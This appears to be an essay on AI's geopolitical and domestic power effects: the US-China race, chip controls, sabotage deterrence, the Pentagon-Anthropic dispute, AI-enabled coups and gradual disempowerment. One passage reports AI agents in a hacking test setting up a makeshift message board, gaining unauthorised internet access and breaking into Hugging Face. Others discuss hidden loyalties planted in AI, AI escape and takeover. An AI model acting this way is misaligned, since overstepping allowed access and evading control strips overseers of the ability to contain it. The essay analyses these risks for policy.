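Angus Maddison estimated that by 1913, output per person was about 45% higher in the United States than in Germany. America also had more land and raw materials per person, so Ding's explanation can't account for the whole gap. The case still shows that a country can lead in important new sciences without having the most productive economy.

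Ding thinks the number of engineers, managers and officials who can put AI to work would matter more than a few months' lead in the laboratory. In 2023 he argued that the usual measures of innovation exaggerated China's strength, because new technology spread slowly through its economy. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) is more pessimistic about the United States, giving it a narrow lead in building AGI but a much less secure position in four other AI races. But if AI could handle much of its own adoption, as the AI Futures Project expects, the country that led in inventing it would quickly lead in using it too.

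Other researchers have tried to list the ways AI would affect a country's power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes five, which can help a country or hurt it:

- economic growth
- control of the information environment
- military strength
- loss of control over the AI itself
- political effects at home

According to the report, AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. A country could build AGI first and end up weaker if it lost control of the system or if mass unemployment destabilized its politics.

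Pruet and colleagues group the effects into three dimensions of state power: the ability to use force and deter attack; the resources behind national strength, which may come to include computing power as they once came to include oil; and a government's ability to understand its rivals and adapt to what they do. Many of the security officials they interviewed considered adoption decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

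### Striking first

The preventive attack that Chan and colleagues warn of could happen even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, because governments act on what they fear. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but nobody can reliably measure how much military advantage an AI system gives, so two rivals could each believe they were about to fall behind.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, proposed using this danger as a deterrent. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no country would try. The rivals might start with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The three men think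 the threat already exists, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing is different. A nuclear power only has to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under the AI version, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. If the final improvements were in software, the rival's data centres might look the same as they had the month before. A country that misjudged its rival's progress could act too late to stop it, or act too early and start an unnecessary war.

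*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the proposal's premises one at a time. It gives about a 70% chance to the premise that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. Its main reason for doubt is that China's nuclear weapons would probably still protect the country. A country that trusts its nuclear deterrent also has less reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence first.

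RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the simplest version of the game the countries end up sabotaging each other. So the threat of sabotage might not keep the peace in the way Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, adds that a country may not know who sabotaged it, which makes retaliation hard to threaten.

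Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough. Under their strategy, "AGI Rideout", it would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. A government that expected to survive a few bad months would have less reason to strike first or to cut corners on safety. The strategy wouldn't help in Aschenbrenner's fastest scenarios, but it would be worth having in almost any other.

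### How long the atomic lead lasted

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied details of the American design. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

A government can have an enormous lead and still be unwilling to do what would make it permanent. During those four years, the United States didn't dominate the world, or even get its way in Berlin. When the Soviet Union blockaded the western half of the city in June 1948, only the United States had the bomb, yet it responded with an airlift. It had only about 50 bombs at the time and didn't want another great war. Some people had wanted it to use the monopoly while it lasted, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet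 Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

An advance can shorten the lead of the country that makes it. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 was so much better than earlier ships that it made Britain's existing fleet, the largest in the world, nearly obsolete. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt write that this gave Germany a chance to compete, and that Britain doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914. They suggest that the contest between the United States and China may likewise depend on which country can keep paying for it.

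A lead in AI might reinforce itself, because AI can help build its successor, whereas an atomic bomb couldn't help anyone design a better bomb. But AI is also easier to copy. After Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium. A spy who stole a trained model would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it.

### How far behind China is

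China makes the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. How far they trail the best American products is the most visible measure of the American lead over China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

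In October, shortly before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity has more direct military value than most skills, so this estimate may be a better guide to the balance of power. But it is harder to interpret now, because Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

A three-month gap is surprisingly small given how unequal the resources are. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China had about 15%. Chinese companies have narrowed the difference partly by renting chips abroad and partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

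In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies considered it one reason among several. Segal notes that China also trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers.

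Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, keeps a follower close to the leader but is a poor way to overtake it, because the stronger model must already exist and the follower must be able to query it. American companies could cut off the suspicious accounts they detect, but they would have to monitor their customers more closely and would probably lose some honest ones.

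### Closing the door on chips

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier controls had mostly stopped China from importing the best chips, but Chinese companies could still use them in other countries. According to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

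Long gaps between releases would put a Chinese company further behind. Suppose its model is three months behind the leaders' on the day it comes out, and the leaders keep improving. After six months without a new release, the company is nine months behind, and after a year it is fifteen months behind. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, but they need the same chips.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens and change the balance of power. That may well be true, but Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and benefits when they have fewer chips.

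China has ways to respond. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Huawei's best AI chips delivered perhaps a third to a half as much computing for the money as Nvidia's, a gap that more spending could cover. He also noted that in a decade China had built new electricity capacity about equal to the United States' total capacity. Chip controls probably lengthen the American lead for a few years, but they also give China a strong reason to stop needing American chips, so they may protect that lead less in the longer run. At the start of December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

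### The models nobody outside can see

Raschka's three-month gap is between published models. On 24 November *Axios* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer thought the strongest could be released safely. If the best internal American model is six months ahead of the best public one, and Chinese companies release every model immediately, the real gap is nine months.

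Chinese companies may be holding back models too. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights and said it rivalled the leading American systems, so the best Chinese open-weight model may not be China's best model. If companies in both countries kept their strongest models secret for equally long, the real gap would still be about three months.

Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their strongest systems internally first, and that these systems would drive an intelligence explosion. Secrecy also prevents distillation, because rivals need access to a model to train on its outputs. A leading company that stopped releasing new models might therefore pull further ahead even as the gap between publicly available models disappeared. But some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think spying could make any lead short-lived.

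If AI made research ten times faster, even a nine-month lead would equal only seven and a half years of research at the ordinary pace, well short of the technological gap in the Gulf War. The present lead could become decisive if AI sped up research far more than tenfold, or if the leader stopped others from following. Otherwise, it would be more like the temporary advantages that great powers have often had.

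### Countries in the middle

Most governments are choosing whom to depend on for AI. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3. Segal writes that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to become indispensable in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres, and to gain more from using AI well than they lose by not inventing it. He doubts this will work if training keeps getting more expensive. He thinks they may never catch up if AI also begins to improve itself.

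Klaassen and Schmidt compare the United States and China to empires, with other countries relying on them for advanced AI as colonies once relied on an imperial centre. Ferguson sees Western Europe and Russia as the clear losers, Europe because of its weak technology industry and outdated armed forces, and Russia because so many of its engineers left after it invaded Ukraine.

But some of these countries have bargaining power. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The owners of Davidson's German factory might also keep most of the profit if several American companies were competing to sell them AI, though they would get a much worse bargain if there were only one seller.

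Open-weight models also make other countries partly less dependent on the United States and China. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. For most purposes, a model three months behind the best is good enough, though during an intelligence explosion it might be nearly useless against the latest one. The country would still depend on others for chips and for the next version, and running a Chinese model in a government ministry carries risks.

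### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leading countries, the United States and China, have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without saying what these were, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

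Turning such promises into a treaty would be difficult because armies and ordinary businesses use the same chips and models. An inspector looking for a forbidden military project would also have to look through a country's commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues volume, therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts, but it is harder to see why an army would make its most secret systems easier for an enemy to identify.

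Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful, since either side could gain so much by breaking it. Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful, because China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and the United States could avoid provoking it. They add that the AI itself could win a race, which gives both governments a reason to cooperate that the Cold War powers never had.

The incident channel could be useful long before any treaty. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese networks, China's leaders would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack. A phone call wouldn't prove that it hadn't, but an early warning with technical details that helped China stop the attack would make it hard to mistake the attack for an act of war.

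## What would happen to companies, governments and citizens

Presidents can make agreements about AI, but private companies build it. Public money paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space travel and the internet. Segal puts the US government's spending on non-military AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do.

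Researchers disagree about who would gain power inside a country. Companies might become more powerful relative to governments. A small group within a company or government might seize power. Citizens might gradually lose influence without anyone deliberately taking it from them. Or courts, elections and competition might keep the powerful in check, as they sometimes have before.

### Companies against states

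Segal thinks the largest AI companies are starting to rival countries in some kinds of power. They could set technical and safety standards before governments do, or cut a weaker country off from their models during a tax dispute. He thinks the balance of power between companies and the state is unsettled in the United States, while in China the Communist Party is clearly in control.

A company has outgrown its regulators before. In the early nineteenth century, Britain's East India Company ruled much of India with an army larger than Britain's own. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 and took over its territory and troops in 1858. This took 85 years, even though Parliament had leverage throughout because it could refuse to renew the charter that gave the company its privileges.

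American AI companies have no army and no charter. Two disputes in 2026 give a better idea of how much power they have.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

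Hegseth relied on two separate laws, according to a court filing by Anthropic (2026), so the company had to fight in two courts. A federal court in San Francisco suspended one designation before the end of March. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck it down, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

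The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and refused in April to pause the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an important operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

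The government had more power to do damage. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times what the contract was worth. Its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The company also warned that the government could do the same to any contractor whose opinions it disliked.

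But the Pentagon didn't get what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept both limits. Segal adds that American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran when the Pentagon imposed the designation, so they evidently found it useful. The government could sustain a long dispute because other companies also make capable models. If one company were far ahead of the rest, blacklisting it might hurt the armed forces more than the company.

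### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 the US government needed information that AI companies had. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

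The public had first heard about the problem indirectly, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to the new standards and cited private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Bitcoin's price plunged that week.

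Companies have kept such secrets with the state before. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers. They kept it quiet after talking to the NSA, which already knew about the method, and outside researchers didn't publish it until about 1990. But this time the companies' account suggests that the government learned of the weaknesses from them, although an intelligence agency that already knew would be unlikely to say so.

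The companies therefore decided when to tell the government, and the government helped decide when to tell everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret their methods and the exact dates they discovered the weaknesses. This makes it harder for criminals to repeat the work, but it also means outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responded by reminding the companies of their promises in the White House Accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution"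 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

An intelligence chief who appeals to a voluntary promise seems to have little law to rely on. According to Digg, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but their joint statement announced no pause. Still, Anthropic had just learned how much defying the government could hurt it, and both companies have good reasons to want the government's goodwill. Neither side clearly had more power, and the people who depended on the encryption had the least say.

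### Seizing power without soldiers

A company or a president might also try to take over the state. In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a long-standing obstacle to this, the need for other people's help. A dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out the paperwork, and either can refuse.

A leader's orders can fail when soldiers and citizens don't cooperate, as happened in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and crowds helped members get inside. Within three hours, the members had voted to end martial law.

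Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 officials and officers, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. All 20 would cooperate only about 12% of the time. If AI did the work of 15 of them, the plan would need only five people, and the chance that all five cooperated would be 59%. (In real coups people watch one another, so one prominent refusal can lead to many more. Replacing the people most likely to refuse first would therefore help a plotter more than these numbers suggest.)

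Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could weaken this protection. Institutions might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. Someone who helps build a system might give it a hidden loyalty, which would remain when other organisations came to rely on it. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. The plotters could be political leaders, military commanders or company executives.

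In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson tells Gultasli that officials can act as a check without openly refusing an order. They can question an order for mass surveillance that might be illegal and work slowly, while an AI system designed for "complete obedience" would carry it out without question or delay.

Developers have not yet made AI completely obedient. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents separate hacking tests. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A plotter whose AI behaved like that could lose control of the coup. This should not reassure everyone else much, because the AI itself might take over, and research that made AI more controllable would also make it more useful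 to a plotter.

The argument is also much weaker for a country whose police and soldiers are still mostly human. Hacking and clever planning can disrupt a government, but someone has to hold government buildings and make people obey afterward. If armed forces adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there should be years to set rules for its use.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend one such rule, which is to train AI systems to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. They also want independent experts to search the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest ones. The Pentagon's case shows that the first proposal may be hard to carry out. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders could also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and the judges were worried that a model might stop unexpectedly. If the company alone wrote the rules,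 it would gain a veto over the armed forces that voters had never given it.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could lose power even if everyone obeyed the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. Citizens have visible control through elections and consumer choice. They also have a less visible form of control because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and therefore have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

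Companies and governments now depend heavily on citizens for work, spending and taxes. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supply roughly five-sixths of federal revenue, while taxes on company profits supply about a tenth. If AI did most of the work, the government would have to collect much more of its money from the owners of AI. Schools that now pay for themselves through their pupils' future taxes would no longer do so.

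No one has to intend this. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government may automate its army because a rival has. Kulveit and colleagues expect each change to make the next one harder to resist. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying, while those workers can no longer strike.

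Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on government payments, but have little influence over what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction. Relative disempowerment seems much easier to reach, because it requires only that people rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

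### What oil did to democracy

Some governments, known as "rentier states", already get much of their money from oil or other resources rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a sign of what AI might do.

The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. After allowing for income, religion and earlier levels of democracy, he found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, and that the effect was stronger in poor countries. He also found signs that governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more internal security. In a 2012 book he calculated that oil-producing countries were about 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

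But Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to address this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found that countries didn't become more autocratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in 2014 and argued that oil began to hinder democracy only around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and kept the money, and afterwards autocracies with a lot of oil were less likely to become democracies. The dispute isn't over, but this explanation fits both sets of results better than the claim that oil is always bad for democracy.

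It also suggests that the worry about AI should be about who receives the profits. A government that owned the AI industry would be like an oil state after nationalisation. A government that taxed a few private AI companies would depend on them for revenue rather than on its citizens, so the companies would gain power relative to the state while the public lost influence over it.

The comparison with oil states is less worrying for established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil seems mostly to have helped existing autocrats stay in power rather than turned democracies into dictatorships. Qatar is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment, since its citizens are among the richest people in the world but can't vote their ruler out.

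The comparison with oil states could also understate the risks of AI. Even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries, hospitals and police, and those people can strike, leak or rebel. AI might supply the money and also do that work, so the state would need fewer people who could resist it.

### Soldiers and the vote

The history of mass armies suggests that people can gain political rights when the state finds them useful. In Sweden, which introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote", and nearly all men got the vote in 1909. Britain roughly tripled its electorate in 1918, after the First World War had drawn millions of men into the army and many women into factories. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam.

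There are just as many cases where military service and voting rights did not go together. Prussia had conscription from 1814, yet until 1918 it gave rich taxpayers far more voting power than the ordinary men who served in its army. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in the army. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who studied how the vote spread around the world, concluded in 2009 that governments mostly gave the vote to poorer men under threat of revolution, and to women when parties expected to gain from their votes.

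Przeworski argues that the threat of revolt won poorer men the vote. If he is right, people's protection came from their ability to revolt rather than their usefulness as soldiers, and AI that could detect and suppress unrest would weaken that protection.

Rights have outlasted the conditions that produced them, though. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid of offending them. This is good evidence that people can keep political power without being economically necessary, but it comes from societies where most other adults still work and nearly everyone expects to grow old.

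### How institutions might adapt

A more hopeful view is that people will notice what is happening and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe with little opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. Historically, Jedlička argues, people have formed movements, changed their minds and fought over new technologies. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland for the idea that inventors may make a technology available, but people decide whether to use it.

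Some of this is already happening. Davidson notes that American communities are opposing the new data centres they can see going up. In the autumn of 2026 a campaign called Team Human began demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Jedlička suggests that people's expectation of superhuman AI might cause the greatest disruption, before the AI exists, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. The fall in Bitcoin's price was a small example, since investors sold before the companies had explained what they had found.

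People can resist a change without controlling it, and a frightened public may support a leader who promises order. Kulveit and colleagues also reply, fairly, that anyone who holds back may lose to a competitor who doesn't. This argument is strongest for competition between countries, because within one country a law can bind all the competitors at once, as laws against child labour did.

Courts have the best recent record of checking power. Judge Lin ruled against a president and a defence secretary in favour of a company they had publicly attacked, and blocked an order that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The appeals court's ruling against the company doesn't undermine that record, because courts need to check companies as well as governments.

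Competition also helps. As long as the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones, a company can't easily force concessions from a government, and journalists, opposition parties and small businesses can use nearly the same tools as the powerful. Davidson also thinks AI could help democracies make decisions faster. He imagines two governments explaining their needs in detail to AI systems, which would examine thousands of possible terms and propose a treaty within a day for the leaders to accept or reject.

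*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the separation of powers to AI. It would treat some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and businesses, with checks among all four. It doesn't claim that AI has rights or feelings. The proposal is useful for spotting power that existing laws miss, but nobody has tried it, and it assumes that a working liberal democracy already exists. Treating a system as an actor could also give its owners an excuse to blame it for their own decisions.

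### Whether people remain necessary

The bottlenecks that might slow economic growth would also protect workers' incomes, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model. But workers' political power would depend on which tasks still need people. If a state still needed nurses and electricians, they could strike and the government would have to listen, although it might be able to break the strike if it no longer needed human soldiers and police officers.

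The number of people a government needs to enforce an unpopular order is a better warning sign than the unemployment rate. A country with full employment could still be in danger of a coup, while one that automated most jobs could remain safe if people kept control of the police, the army and the courts, and if the law gave them a share of AI's profits that a government couldn't easily take away.

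### Whether the best systems stay secret

Wide access to AI doesn't protect people if companies never release their strongest models, and companies have two reasons to withhold them. A model that is good at ordinary programming may also be good at breaking into computers. And during an intelligence explosion, as Davidson explains, a company might earn more by using its chips to build the next model than by selling the current one. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control a very powerful technology.

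So far the delays have been short. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview, which was able to hack software, to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The cryptography findings are more worrying because unreleased models produced them, and outsiders can't tell how long the companies had been using those models. *Axios* reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

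Releasing every AI model to the public would help criminals, but if companies kept them all to themselves, power would be concentrated in those companies. A compromise would be to give courts, legislatures, independent auditors and security researchers access to the strongest models before the public gets it. The choice of who gets early access would then matter a great deal, and the company that developed Mythos Preview made that choice itself. Chan and colleagues want governments to require regular reports on how companies use AI internally, because existing rules either don't properly cover internal use or don't specify what to report.

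### Whether checks can act in time

The Pentagon designated Anthropic in March, and the appeals court ruled nearly seven months later, in late September. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a case of that length would span more than five years of progress at today's pace. By the time a court ruled on who may use a particular model, people would have long since stopped using it.

Institutions that are usually slow can act quickly when the rules are clear. The court in San Francisco suspended one designation within weeks. South Korea's assembly took less than three hours to vote to end martial law, because the constitution already allowed it to do so by majority vote. Legislatures have no comparable rule for responding when a company reports that its AI research has begun to accelerate.

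Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses and put them into effect as evidence comes in. For example, a law could require that once AI does a certain share of a company's research unsupervised, the company must give inspectors access and get permission before giving its systems more authority. Legislators could spend a year debating the threshold, as long as they finished before a company reached it.
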